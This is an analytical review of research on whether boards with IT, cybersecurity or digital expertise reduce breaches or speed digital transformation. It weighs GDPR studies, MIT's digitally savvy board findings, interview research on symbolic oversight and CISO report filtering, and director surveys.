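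The adoption of the GDPR probably didn't cause many boards to appoint cyber or IT experts. Klein and colleagues found that the share of companies with such an expert on the board rose from 17.3% before adoption to 23.4% afterwards, or from about 363 companies to 489. They then used healthcare companies as a control group, because a US health privacy law already covered them. The share rose just as fast there, with an estimated difference of 0.00. Healthcare companies with European users also had to comply with the GDPR, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the published version, which reports that boards outside healthcare added more experts.

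Few of the new experts seem to have joined the audit committee, where Ashraf and colleagues found benefits. The share of audit committees with an expert rose by only half a percentage point, or about 11 companies. This small rise also suggests that companies did more than rewrite the biographies of existing directors. Before the law, about two thirds of the companies with an expert had one on the audit committee, so rewritten biographies should have raised the audit committee share by more.

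Companies that had mentioned "cyber" in their 2014 annual reports were about five percentage points more likely to add an expert to their boards, and companies whose share prices fell around the law's passage were also more likely to do so. The companies that added experts had about 54% lower odds of a reported breach from 2017 to 2019, even though fear of an attack apparently encouraged the appointments.

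That result is fragile, because it narrowly passes the usual threshold for significance in a logistic model and misses it in a probit model. Adding an expert to the board also had no relationship with later media coverage of a company's data security. Klein and colleagues couldn't estimate the effect of adding experts to audit or risk committees because none of the companies that did so had a breach, which is unsurprising with so few companies. As with technology committees, the boards that added experts may also have been more careful in general.

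According to the University of East Anglia, another study found that US companies subject to the GDPR became less likely to report a data breach after enforcement began, mainly because breaches from hacking and malware fell. The researchers suggest that companies invested more in security, perhaps because more specialized boards paid attention to it. But the law also threatened fines of up to 4% of global revenue, which gave managers their own reason to spend more, so researchers can't use it to isolate the effect of directors.

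Sudden deaths of directors would provide a cleaner test, because they have nothing to do with the state of the company's systems. Researchers could compare companies that lost an IT expert this way with companies that lost some other director. But they would need a very large sample or many years of data. If one director in 200 died in office each year, the 489 companies in Klein and colleagues' sample that had an IT expert would supply only two or three cases a year.

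## Technology expertise and digital transformation

Boards also recruit technology experts to help with digital transformation, which means adopting new strategies and business models that new information technologies make possible. In 2012, for example, the coffee and doughnut chain Dunkin' launched a phone app for payments and loyalty rewards. By 2016, almost $500 million of its annual sales started on mobile devices, according to Relihan in *The one thing missing from your board of directors*. Filatotchev, Lanzolla and Syrigos (2023), in *Impact of CEO's Digital Technology Orientation and Board Characteristics on Firm Value*, cite a McKinsey estimate that about half of digital transformations do not fully meet their goals.

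### Measuring transformation

A breach has a date, but a transformation can take years and has no clear end. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, each with its own blind spot:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Digital terms in annual reports or letters to shareholders | Companies that talk without acting, or act without talking |
| Software and other digital assets in the accounts | Rented cloud services, and whether anyone uses the software |
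| Digital patents | New ways of working that nobody patents |
| Visible steps, such as opening an online shop | Whether the step succeeded |
| Survey answers | The difference between a good company and an optimistic respondent |
| Growth, profit or market value | Whether technology had anything to do with it |

Counting technology words in annual reports is easy to do for thousands of companies, but it can overstate how much a company has changed if it mostly talks about technology. Suppose one bank moves all its payments to a new system and mentions this twice in its annual report, while a rival runs a small trial and uses the words "cloud", "blockchain" and "AI" forty times. The rival would score higher on a word count. Jin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Do political connections facilitate or inhibit firms' digital transformation?*, used a language model to read the annual reports of private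 Chinese listed companies. A model can separate "we installed" from "we are exploring" better than a count can, but its results still depend on the company's own account.

The problem is worse in research on directors, because a director with an IT background may change what the company writes. Chinese annual reports include directors' work histories, so a new director's biography alone can raise the count unless researchers search only the sections about the business. The director may also encourage managers to describe ordinary projects in digital terms. The count of cybersecurity terms in the 2025 manuscript on directors' IT degrees has the same weakness.

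### Which boards need an expert

Nolan and McFarlan (2005), in *Information Technology and the Board of Directors*, argued that the right oversight depends on what a company uses IT for. "Defensive" IT keeps existing systems secure and running. "Offensive" IT gives the company an edge over competitors, through new services or much lower costs. A company may need a lot of either, both or neither, which gives four modes:

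| Mode | Need for reliability | Need for new technology | Example in 2005 | Recommended oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Low | Low | The clothing company Zara | Audit committee, with help from an IT expert |
| Factory | High | Low | American Airlines | Audit committee, with help from an IT expert |
| Turnaround | Low | High | A cement company fitting its trucks with GPS | IT committee with at least one IT expert |
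| Strategic | High | High | Boeing, while developing the 787 | IT committee chaired by an IT expert |

A company in support mode can survive repeated outages of up to 12 hours, while one in factory mode loses business within a minute of an outage. Nolan and McFarlan thought a separate IT committee would be a waste of time for many companies, such as small retailers and book publishers. They also warned that many talented CIOs and CTOs would make poor committee members, because the role requires seeing the business as a whole and explaining technology without jargon.

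If they are right, a single average effect of IT-expert directors isn't very informative. An expert who prevents outages at an airline may have nothing useful to do at a publisher, and a study that pools the two will find a weak effect. The kind of expert a company needs may also change over time. American Airlines was in turnaround mode when it built its SABRE reservation system, and moved to factory mode once it depended on that system constantly.

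The framework is based on observations of hundreds of companies over 40 years, not on a statistical test, and parts of it are dated. Few large companies could now get through a 12-hour outage without serious harm, so the support category has probably shrunk.

Turel and Bart (2014) tested the idea with data from 171 board members. Boards oversaw IT more closely where the company had a greater need for reliable or innovative systems, as Nolan and McFarlan advised. But closer oversight was associated with better performance whatever the company's needs. Turel and Bart concluded that boards that match their oversight to current needs may overlook new ways of using IT.

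The directors supplied the data on both oversight and performance, and an optimistic director will tend to rate both highly. Suppose that true oversight and performance are unrelated, but that optimism accounts for a fifth of the variation in each rating. The two ratings would then have a correlation of 0.20. With 171 respondents, a correlation that strong would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred, so it would count as statistically significant. Using performance figures from the companies' accounts would remove this problem.

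The same group ran several follow-up studies. Turel, Liu and Bart (2019), in *Is board IT governance a silver bullet?*, surveyed 89 directors and found that financial performance rose with both board oversight of IT and how well the company ran its IT. Turel, Liu and Bart, in *Board-Level Information Technology Governance Effects on Organizational Performance*, found that part of the benefit came from a better match between IT and business strategy, and that an authoritarian style of governance weakened it. Liu, Turel and Bart (2019), in *Board IT Governance in Context*, surveyed 110 board members and found that the benefit also depended on how fast the company's environment was changing. These refinements are sensible, but surveys of directors have the same problem of optimistic answers. The studies also concern how actively boards oversee IT, which a board can do without an IT-expert director.

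### Digitally savvy boards

The best-known claim that directors' technology expertise benefits companies comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Peter Weill, Stephanie Woerner and two company directors defined digital savvy as an understanding, gained from experience and education, of how emerging technologies will affect a business's success over the next decade. To measure it for *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they analyzed surveys, interviews, company communications and the biographies of 40,000 directors, and extracted 275 words and phrases that suggested exposure to digital ways of working.

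Of 1,233 US-listed companies with revenues above $1 billion, 295 (24%) had at least three savvy directors. MIT Sloan (2019) reported that these companies had 38% higher revenue growth, 34% higher growth in market value, 34% higher return on assets and 17% higher profit margins than the others. These are presumably relative differences, so 38% higher growth would mean, for example, 6.9% a year instead of 5%. Companies with one or two savvy directors did little better than companies with none. A board chair told the researchers that one savvy director had changed little and two had mostly talked to each other, but with three, digital matters came up in every conversation.

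That explanation is plausible. But a threshold at three can also appear when directors make no difference at all. Suppose that a fifth of the companies in an industry have digital businesses that grow by 8% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. Every board has ten members. Because digital businesses attract digital people, each director is savvy with a chance of 40% at the digital companies and 10% at the others. The expected result is:

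| Savvy directors (invented example) | Share of all companies | Share of these that are digital businesses | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| One or two | 50% | 6% | 5.2% |
| Three or more | 22% | 75% | 7.2% |

In this example, companies with three or more savvy directors grow about 41% faster than the others, and having one or two seems to make almost no difference. Both results are close to MIT's, even though the directors here have no influence on growth. The pattern appears because an ordinary company may have one or two savvy directors, but a company with three or more is usually digital.

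Comparing companies with their industry peers, as the MIT team did, removes only some of this, since an industry can contain both an online bank and a traditional one. Business models differ in other ways too. Dunkin', one of the 295, had a net profit margin of 22.9% in 2016, against 9.7% for its industry, and Relihan presents this as a result of the app. But Dunkin' mostly collected fees from franchisees, who paid for the staff and the coffee, so it would probably have had a high margin without the app.

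The MIT team repeated its analysis in 2024 with the same 275 keywords, as Woerner reports in *Digitally Savvy Boards*. By then 72% of boards qualified as digitally savvy, and the team found no significant link with financial performance. The link returned only when the team switched to keywords for newer technologies such as AI.

Woerner interprets the result to mean that the older kind of savvy has become "table stakes", something every company needs. If so, the 28% of companies without it should be falling behind, and with some 700 to 800 companies in that group, a gap as large as the one in 2019 should have been easy to see. No such gap appeared, possibly because companies had learned to put digital words in directors' biographies, so the keywords no longer identified real knowledge. Boards that the keywords missed may also have learned from consultants and training what others had learned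 by recruiting. Or the keywords may never have measured a cause of better performance. In 2019 they picked out companies close to the technologies then in fashion, and if researchers keep updating the list to match the latest fashion, it will keep picking out companies that investors currently favor.

This kind of selection should be even stronger for managers, who are the most likely to come from a company's own line of business. *Only 7% of Larger Companies Have Digitally Savvy Executive Teams* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2021) found that companies where more than half of the top managers were digitally savvy outperformed the rest on growth and valuation by over 48%. Managers also have more power than outside directors, so either selection or the managers' own influence could explain the larger gap. According to Board Agenda, academics at the University of Westminster found a much smaller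 difference, estimating that a digital expert on the board could improve performance by as much as 5%.

### Regression studies of listed companies

A stronger design follows the same companies as their boards change. Filatotchev and colleagues did this with firm fixed effects, using 2,332 firm-years from 156 S&P 500 companies between 2003 and 2019. Their outcome is Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by the value in its accounts. A high Q means investors expect a lot from the company.

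One study examined how investors react when a chief executive is enthusiastic about digital technology. It measured enthusiasm by using software to compare each chief executive's annual letter to shareholders with a popular management book, *The Digital Transformation Playbook*, and then subtracting the industry average. It scored boards on the share of directors with digital education, digital jobs or experience in a digital industry. These criteria are broad enough to include degrees in engineering or physics and careers in car making or aerospace, but only about half of the companies had such a director.

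Q was higher in the year after a letter that was more digital than the industry average, and the difference grew with the board's digital expertise:

effect of digital talk on Q = 0.17 + 0.11 × board expertise score

For a board one standard deviation above the average (a score of 1.96), the effect of digital talk on Q is about 0.39. A typical increase in digital talk is 0.14, so Q rises by 0.054, or 3.3% of its average of 1.63. For a board with the lowest score in the sample (−1.18), the same increase raises Q by only 0.3%. The paper reports 5% for boards with high expertise and 0.8% for those with low expertise, perhaps because it treats a rise of 0.05 in Q as 5%.

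The board's expertise had no significant relationship with Q when the chief executive's letter was no more digital than the industry average (coefficient 0.01, p = 0.20). Digital talk in the letters also had almost no correlation with research spending (0.07) or capital spending (−0.05). The study therefore shows that investors reward digital promises more when the board looks able to keep them, but not that the company transformed. Filatotchev and colleagues accept much of this. They treat the letters as signals and argue that investors may value those that fit their expectations, even without compelling evidence that the strategy will work. This argument is close to the institutional account of why boards appoint experts.

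Fixed effects don't rule out the possibility that a successful digital service explains the results. A company that launches one may praise it in the annual letter, recruit digital directors and rise in value, all within a year or two. Filatotchev and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured trait could overturn their basic result about digital talk if its correlations with digital talk and with Q, after adjustment, both exceeded about 0.08. None of the traits they measured came close, but a successful digital service seems more likely to reach that threshold than firm size or debt. Their sample also consists mainly of survivors. They started with companies in the index in 2003, and the average company supplied 15 of a possible 17 years of data, so businesses that collapsed mid-transformation can have contributed very little.

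Studies of Chinese listed companies usually look at innovation or productivity rather than investor reaction. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Experts on the board*, used data from 2008 to 2022 and found more digital innovation at companies with IT-savvy directors. They trace this to faster digital transformation, less short-sighted management and more cooperation with universities and research institutes. The association was stronger at companies with more active boards and access to better digital infrastructure. *Board digital expertise and digital innovation* (2025) reports a similar pattern at Chinese commercial banks. Banks with more digital experts on the board had more and better innovation, which was in turn associated with better performance.

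Patents are harder to inflate than words as a measure of digital innovation. Cao and Wu (2025), in *Executives' IT background and corporate digital technology innovation*, found that listed companies whose executives had IT backgrounds produced more digital patents between 2011 and 2021. The effect was especially clear for invention patents, which Chinese examiners check more thoroughly than other types. It was also larger outside the IT sector, so it does not only reflect software companies employing software people. However, the study covers executives, who can order research projects themselves, so the result may not apply to directors.

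In *Directors' IT expertise and firms' total factor productivity*, Yuan, Dang and colleagues (2024) used hand-collected data on non-financial companies from 2005 to 2020 and found that companies whose directors had IT expertise were significantly more productive. Total factor productivity is the output that a company gets from a given amount of labor and capital, so a company can't raise it just by using digital vocabulary. The association was stronger in markets with little competition, perhaps because managers there face less pressure from rivals and a demanding board matters more. Pricing power could also explain the pattern. Researchers usually estimate output from sales revenue, so companies that can charge high prices look more productive, and they may also find it easier to recruit sought-after directors.

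Selection threatens all of these findings. It should make experts look better than they are, because ambitious companies recruit them for projects that managers have already planned. Lagged measures don't solve this, since managers may have made the plan before the expert was appointed. The bias runs the other way for experts who join after a failure, who look worse than they are.

Directors' connections may matter as much as their technical knowledge. In *Director Network and Corporate Digital Technology Innovation*, Li, Liu and Xu (2025) found more digital innovation at Chinese companies whose directors were better connected to other boards. If directors with IT expertise tend to be well connected, studies that omit networks will attribute some of the effect of those connections to expertise.

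*Inertia or Adaptability?* (Hensellek, König and colleagues, 2025) examined how quickly and aggressively 75 established US retailers took up e-commerce from 1995 to 2019, using 1,111 firm-years of data. According to Ferncombe, in *The Hidden Influence Behind Digital Transformation*, the study tracked concrete steps such as opening an online shop or forming an alliance. This makes it one of the few studies in the field that doesn't depend on what companies wrote or what investors thought. Retailers moved faster when their outside directors had strong ties to the established business elite, and more slowly when those directors had deep knowledge of the old way of doing business.

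The old knowledge in that study was of traditional retailing, so the result isn't evidence against IT-expert directors. It does suggest a risk in appointing them once and relying on them for years. A former CIO who spent a career on systems the company now wants to replace may know many reasons why replacing them is difficult. The usual measures of expertise don't distinguish that director from one who has just moved a similar company to the cloud.

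### Faster change and exposure to failure

A director who speeds up digital transformation may also expose the company to more cyber and IT failures. New apps, suppliers and stores of customer data create new ways in for attackers, and every change to a working system can break it. *Information Technology Innovativeness and Data-Breach Risk*, which covers breaches from 2013 to 2021, found a higher risk at companies that were more innovative in IT. *Being digital to being vulnerable* followed 3,604 brands over ten years and scored their digital efforts in websites, mobile, digital marketing and social media. Breaches were more likely and more severe when brands put more effort into mobile and digital marketing. This is consistent with digital growth creating more openings for attackers, although popular digital brands may attract more hackers regardless of their security.

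These findings complicate the research on directors and breaches. As a rough approximation:

number of failures = amount of digital activity × failures per unit of activity

Suppose an IT-expert director cuts each system's failure rate by 15% and also persuades the company to do 30% more of its business digitally. The company then has about 10% more failures (1.30 × 0.85 ≈ 1.1). A researcher who adjusts for digital activity will find that the director reduced failures by 15%, while one who doesn't will find that the director increased them by 10%. Both estimates would be right, but the first matters more to someone judging the director's skill at security, and the second to a customer whose data the company holds. Shareholders might accept the extra failures if the new business earns enough.

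Breach counts also miss project failures, the kind most typical of a transformation. Nolan and McFarlan describe how the candy maker Hershey's expanded a new business management system and, by Halloween, still couldn't track orders and inventory. No data was stolen, but they put the cost at $151 million. The technology company EDS, also without any data theft, lost $2 billion on a contract to build an intranet for the US Navy, so even a company full of technologists can fail at such a project.

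No study seems to have tracked board expertise, the pace of transformation and later failures at the same companies. Research on transformation covers only patents, productivity or market value, and research on breaches seldom measures how much of the business had gone digital. The European Central Bank's 2020 report comes closest. In it, banks with more IT experts on their boards reported more spending on IT innovation, less downtime and fewer attacks. Replacing an unreliable old system can make a bank more modern and safer, so faster change needn't bring more failures. But the banks' own spending figures don't show whether a transformation worked.

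## What directors and security chiefs say in interviews and surveys

Company records can link expert directors to later failures, but they don't show what those directors do in meetings. To find out, Michelle Lowry, Anthony Vance and Marshall Vance of Virginia Tech interviewed 38 people for *Inexpert Supervision*. Twenty were directors, five of them cyber experts. Eleven were executives in charge of security, most of them CISOs, and seven were consultants who advise boards. They interviewed three people twice, for a total of 41 interviews averaging 50 minutes.

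A director counted as an expert only if they claimed expertise and had managed cybersecurity directly. The five experts had spent between five and 18 years in technical executive jobs. The researchers also included executives and consultants, which let them check what directors said about themselves. In three cases they interviewed both a director and a CISO who reported to that director.

### When oversight is only symbolic

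The researchers wanted to know whether expertise makes oversight substantive or leaves it symbolic. Oversight is substantive when directors can judge a security program independently of the people who run it, and symbolic when they follow accepted practice but can't test what management tells them. Two boards can look the same from outside, each hearing from the CISO every quarter and asking ten questions, even if only one of them learns whether the company is safe.

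The researchers attribute the symbolic oversight described in these interviews to directors' lack of knowledge. Earlier researchers mostly blamed powerful managers, or boards that wanted to impress outsiders. Neither explanation fits well here, because CISOs have little power compared with directors, and the non-expert directors believed in what they were doing. If the researchers are right about the interviews, a greater threat of lawsuits would change little, because these directors already think they are doing the job properly.

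### What experts do differently

Directors oversee security mainly by asking questions. Most of the experts in *Inexpert Supervision* thought that non-experts ask fewer and shallower ones, such as "How are we doing?" or, after a breach in the news, whether it could happen to their company. Some non-experts rely on lists of questions from bodies such as NACD. One consultant said that anyone can download a first question, but expertise shows in the follow-ups, which depend on the CISO's answers. An expert director described briefings in which the CISO talks like an engineer and the lawyers and business graduates on the board nod, but the two sides don't communicate.

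In *Where Are We On Cyber?* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews in the UK, Opdenbusch reports that board members often don't ask the right questions because they fear looking like IT novices. They then depend on whoever briefs them, and their role in cybersecurity shrinks to approving budgets.

Boards without expertise also rely on the CISO to teach them. Training is harmless, but some CISOs also told the board what a good security program looks like, how advanced the company's own program should be, and which reports directors should want. One took an article listing the top ten questions boards should ask a CISO, filled in the answers, and gave it to the directors before they could ask. The researchers call this circular governance, because the executive under review sets the terms of the review. Chief financial officers have less opportunity to do this because audit committee members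 already know how to read accounts.

A CISO who chooses how to present security to the board can also leave things out. One CISO said that a CIO they worked under wanted every board presentation to show performance as favorably as possible. The next CIO refused to let the board see measures that made security spending look inefficient. Several non-expert directors doubted that CISOs hide much, and one compared CISOs to internal auditors.

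To check how common such filtering is, the researchers surveyed more CISOs, asking what percentage of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their bosses look better. The median answer among the 33 who replied was 40%, and only one person answered zero. This evidence is weak because only 2% of those surveyed replied, leaving out roughly 1,600 others, and CISOs with a grievance may have been keener to reply. Respondents were also guessing about other people. Few would answer zero about any profession, so it means little that only one did.

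The interviewees also believed that experts are better at noticing when a report has been filtered. That is plausible, but it's mostly an opinion about what experts could do. In the closest thing to a concrete case, an expert director's questions revealed that the CISO still focused on keeping intruders out and gave too little thought to those already inside. The company replaced the CISO, and the director doubted that the board would have known to do so otherwise.

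Expert directors may also take on work between meetings, which the researchers call "stepping up". In the best-documented case, a director who was a working CIO suggested an independent review of the company's security. The other directors asked what she was worried about, and she said she couldn't know until somebody looked. The company's CISO told the researchers that her push was good for the team, and that without her there would have been no outside review and probably no system for measuring how mature the security program was.

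That case is the study's strongest evidence because the person who had to do the extra work confirms that the director caused it. It also shows how an expert director could raise the number of reported breaches by having outside reviewers look for problems.

Non-expert directors sometimes put in extra hours too, but get less out of them. One met the CIO and CISO every two months to go through security in depth, and found it overwhelming. The CIO described these meetings as three to four hours of training for the director. Another concern was about expert directors, who one CISO thought might get too involved and take up the security team's time.

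### How much the interviews can support

The researchers sorted the interviewees' opinions on three points. The totals vary because not everyone expressed a view on each.

| Share who answered yes | Non-expert directors | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise substantially affects how directors question the CISO | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Filtering of reports by CISOs is a concern | 4 of 12 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |
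| Effective oversight of cybersecurity requires expertise | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

The non-experts' figures on filtering contain a mistake, because the paper's counts add up to 12 people but its percentages match five out of 13. The pattern is the same either way.

Five expert directors is a very small sample. If only 55% of expert directors held a view, five picked at random would all share it about one time in 20. The researchers found interviewees through referrals rather than at random, and people tend to refer others they know and respect. They kept recruiting until new interviews stopped producing new themes, which shows they had heard most of what this network had to say, but people outside it might have said something else. One of the five was also an executive of the company, so only four were the independent outsiders that most of the debate is about.

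Expert directors have an interest in believing that expertise matters, and non-experts have an interest in believing that it doesn't. *Inexpert Supervision* acknowledges both biases. Executives have mixed interests. A consultant said that a knowledgeable director gives the CISO someone to talk to and brings security more funding, which gives CISOs a reason to want one. But another executive pointed out that such a director demands more of whoever is presenting. CISOs who ask for one are therefore also asking for tougher questioning, which makes their testimony worth more than that of the expert directors.

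The biggest limitation is that the researchers didn't measure failures or compare breaches, downtime and recovery times at companies with and without expert directors. They treated oversight as substantive because informed people considered it so. The interviews explain how an expert could make a company safer, which the statistical studies can't do, but they don't establish that companies with experts are safer.

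### Why boards don't recruit experts

Interviewees said that so few boards have a cyber expert because candidates are scarce and many directors think a security specialist would contribute little on other subjects. Some also feared that the rest of the board would rely on the expert too much. The researchers doubt that scarcity explains much at large companies, which could probably attract candidates if they tried. One board in the study, at a Fortune 100 company in an especially vulnerable industry, had recently added new directors but still had no cyber expert.

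The researchers' main explanation is that non-experts think they already do the job adequately. These directors cited their general business experience, regular meetings with the CISO, training and freedom to hire consultants. One said boards are in the business of judgment, not expertise. Another, who had invited the company's CISO to join the interview, said an expert director wouldn't improve oversight. The CISO disagreed and predicted that an expert would make oversight deeper and more structured.

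A third of the non-experts, however, thought that effective oversight requires expertise, and one called the lack of a cyber expert a hole in the board's governance. *Inexpert Supervision* also cites a survey that asked 577 US directors how effective their boards were in 19 areas of responsibility, and cybersecurity ranked last. Directors may consider their oversight of security good enough but still weaker than their other work.

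### The case for generalists

Many organizations argued against specialist directors when the SEC proposed that companies disclose directors' cyber expertise. The online appendix to *Inexpert Supervision* lists 191 comment letters, of which 83 discussed this proposal, with 48 opposed and 27 in favor. The New York Stock Exchange feared that smaller companies would lose the competition for the few suitable candidates. The accounting firm Deloitte wrote that boards are too small to hold an expert in every critical area. PPG, a manufacturer, argued that a cyber expert is more useful in management than on the board. Supporters included the Council of Institutional Investors and the chief executive of the pension fund CalPERS. The letters contain arguments about disclosure and don't provide evidence about breaches.

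In *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity*, Proudfoot and Madnick (2026) draw on interviews with over 75 directors and executives who deal with boards. They list a lack of expertise as one of three main problems with how boards govern security, but conclude that adding expert directors is the wrong remedy because attack methods change so fast that even experts fall behind. One director, who lived in Silicon Valley and served as the technology specialist on several boards, admitted to struggling to keep up. Proudfoot and Madnick advise boards to concentrate on choosing and supervising good security executives, because most directors already know how to judge executives.

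An expert director in *Inexpert Supervision* complained that most boards can only assess their executives' credibility. Proudfoot and Madnick recommend something close to this. Its success depends on whether directors who don't understand security can tell a good CISO from a persuasive one. A consultant in *Inexpert Supervision* had seen talented CISOs charm boards when things were going badly. Proudfoot and Madnick suggest watching how executives perform in real and simulated incidents. Drills let directors see for themselves whether people know their roles, but a CISO who is calm in a crisis may still have neglected the routine repairs that would have prevented it.

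*Recommendations for Advancing Cybersecurity Governance in the Boardroom* (Proudfoot, Cram and colleagues, 2026) describes related research involving 27 hours of interviews with 42 directors, board advisers and executives. Like the Virginia Tech study, this research collects opinions. The two groups of researchers interviewed similar people but reached opposite conclusions about recruiting experts. Both think boards understand too little about security, but they disagree about whether a part-time director can supply the missing knowledge.

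Kavitha Mariappan and John Murphy, executives at the data-security company Rubrik, argue in NACD's *Why Boards Need Collective Cybersecurity Literacy* that having one expert can make the rest of the board less careful. They call this a "silo of one". In their account, the CISO finishes a briefing, the other directors glance at the expert, the expert nods, and the board moves on. They add that a CISO who left the job three years ago may have out-of-date knowledge. They want every director to know enough to ask what an attack would cost and how quickly the business could recover. They present no data, and Rubrik helps fund NACD.

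A CISO in *Inexpert Supervision* described directors turning to the expert for a thumbs-up once the CISO had left the room, and considered this a benefit. However, a non-expert director whose board had an expert said that everyone still asked questions.

Deference isn't always harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert has a 50% chance of noticing a serious omission in the CISO's report, and that nine directors each form their own view:

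| Chance that each non-expert notices | Nine non-experts | One expert, and eight others who defer completely | One expert, and eight others who stay alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 61% | 50% | 78% |

If non-experts notice very little, the board gains from an expert even when the other directors stop paying attention. If they notice a bit more, complete deference to the expert leaves the board worse off than having no expert. These figures probably overstate how much the non-experts would catch, because people with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same things, so nine of them catch less than nine independent observers would. In every row, the board does best when it has an expert and the others stay alert. Mariappan and Murphy accept this too, since they say that appointing an expert can be a necessary first step.

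The argument that board seats are scarce is harder to dismiss. Even if an expert improves oversight of security, the same seat might have gone to someone who would have prevented a bad acquisition. The Virginia Tech researchers, summarizing their study in *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, recommend considering a cyber expert mainly at companies more exposed to attack, but say they didn't weigh all the costs and benefits. Some security executives share the generalists' doubts. One in the study questioned whether a seat reserved for technology would benefit a company that doesn't sell it, even though such a director would presumably have been an ally for that executive's department.

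### Who sits on cybersecurity committees

A study of 239 members of committees that oversee cybersecurity at 62 companies found that only one had formal education in cybersecurity and 16 had relevant practical experience. If expertise were essential, one would expect to find more of it on these committees. The figures come from a 2025 conference paper that Proudfoot and Madnick cite without giving its authors or title.

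Practical experience is the most useful of these measures, since many security chiefs learned the work on the job. About 7% of the members, or 16 people, had it. Even if each of them served at a different company, 46 of the 62 committees, or about three quarters, had nobody with practical experience. Adding the six members with formal education, training or certificates brings the share with any background in the field to only 9%, even if the two groups don't overlap.

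Frank found that cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches. If those committees were similar to the ones above, most of them probably had no experts, and any benefit would have come from giving a few directors clear responsibility and regular time for the subject, a role generalists can fill. Bai's finding that companies disclosed breaches sooner when the audit committee was responsible for cyber risk also supports this explanation. Both findings have other possible explanations, but they are better evidence for the generalists' case than anything its supporters cite.

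### What directors tell surveys

Surveys include more directors than interviews do, but they reveal less about what happens in meetings. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) asked about 160 people to agree or disagree with statements on cybersecurity:

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| My own understanding is strong enough for effective oversight | 73% | 18% | 9% |
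| My board's collective understanding is strong enough | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| My board is confident that the company can respond effectively to a major incident | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| My board would benefit from recruiting a director with cybersecurity expertise | 27% | 35% | 37% |

These answers match what the Virginia Tech researchers heard from many non-experts. Most directors think they understand enough, and more oppose recruiting an expert than support it. With 160 respondents, each figure could be off by up to about eight percentage points by chance. The people who answer such surveys may also take more interest in governance than those who don't.

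Directors sound less confident when asked about something specific. Recamara (2026), in *Seven in 10 boards now build cyber into enterprise risk*, describes a survey by the insurance broker Willis in which 70% of organizations included cyber risk among the risks their board oversees. Only 46% felt that their board understood whether security spending works. A director can honestly claim a good general understanding of cyber risk without knowing whether last year's budget reduced it, which is arguably the most important thing to ask a CISO.

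Security chiefs describe similar limits. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that 95% of CISOs regularly update their boards, but the boards mostly listen. The data come from the research firm IANS, the recruiter Artico Search and the CAP Group, which advises directors on cybersecurity. According to IANS's press release of the same title (2026), only 30% of boards call their relationship with the CISO strong and collaborative. One would expect regular reports with little discussion if much oversight is symbolic.

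Having an expert doesn't guarantee confidence either. In an older NACD survey, *Survey Results Part One Board Directors Have Work to Do on Cybersecurity*, directors reported that over three quarters of boards had at least one cyber expert, but only three in ten rated their board highly on overseeing a cyber crisis. Stricter counts find far fewer experts, so many of these experts probably had only a loose connection to the field. Most boards without an expert were not prioritizing recruiting one.

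PwC's 2026 survey seems to show growing concern about expertise. Among directors who thought at least one colleague should be replaced, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% in 2025. With samples of 299 and 332, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But PwC calls insufficient expertise the "primary reason", although directors could choose as many reasons as they liked. Because 55% of all directors wanted to replace someone, only about a fifth of everyone surveyed cited expertise. The question also didn't specify the kind of expertise, so some of them may have wanted a colleague who knew more about finance or the company's industry.

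PwC contrasts this with the 27% who rated specialized expertise as very important in their next candidate. The question gave cyber, AI and sustainability together as examples, which may have lowered that figure. A director who wanted a security specialist but cared little about sustainability might have given a lower rating. The answers of directors who would replace a colleague are more telling, since only 36% of them said that their board considers gaps in skills when it plans for new members.

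Directors show much less confidence about artificial intelligence. When PwC asked them to pick up to three skills that the board as a whole needs to strengthen, 71% of 594 directors picked AI. The AI-related risks that concerned them most were cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property, which the survey combined into one option that 69% chose. Large investments without clear returns concerned 44%, and relying too much on AI outputs at the expense of human judgment concerned 35%.

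Boards' attention to AI has grown very quickly. In an NACD (2026) survey of 132 directors in June 2026, 65% listed AI among the top issues for their board's next quarter, up from 27% in early 2025. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reports the results of a survey of 772 directors and senior executives around the world, which the consulting firm conducted with the recruitment platform BoardProspects around the end of 2025.

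BDO's June 2026 survey of directors contains a similar tension. Directors expect keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their most significant challenge (Jaeger 2026, *BDO 2026 Board Survey*), yet 80% said their board had a clear governance framework for overseeing AI adoption and cybersecurity risk (Geller). That question combines two subjects, so a director whose board has a long-standing security policy and a vague plan for AI might still answer yes. A framework also shows only that the board has adopted a procedure, which a board whose oversight was purely symbolic would also have done.

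Few boards seem to be responding by recruiting specialists. In PwC's *Caribbean Corporate Governance Survey 2026* (2026), 41% of directors in Bermuda strongly agreed that their board had the skills to oversee AI strategy, but only 7% prioritized AI expertise in new members. Directors may prefer to learn the subject themselves, as many do with cybersecurity. In another NACD survey, with 166 respondents, 72% said directors had taken part in individual education on cyber risk, and 62% said they had used outside advisers. Only 36% reported education for the full board, although the case for generalists depends on shared knowledge.

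Most of these surveys come from organizations that sell advice, training, insurance or recruitment to boards, and which benefit from publicizing gaps. The figures are still useful evidence of what directors believe, but they can't show whether confident directors oversee security better than worried ones. An expert who knows how much can go wrong may well give a lower rating than a colleague who doesn't.

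### Testing directors directly

A scenario experiment could avoid many of these problems by measuring performance instead of collecting opinions about expertise. Researchers would give every participant the same fictional CISO report, with a serious problem left out or buried, and record who notices it and what they ask next. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on cybersecurity with company directors, perhaps because directors are busy and hard to recruit.

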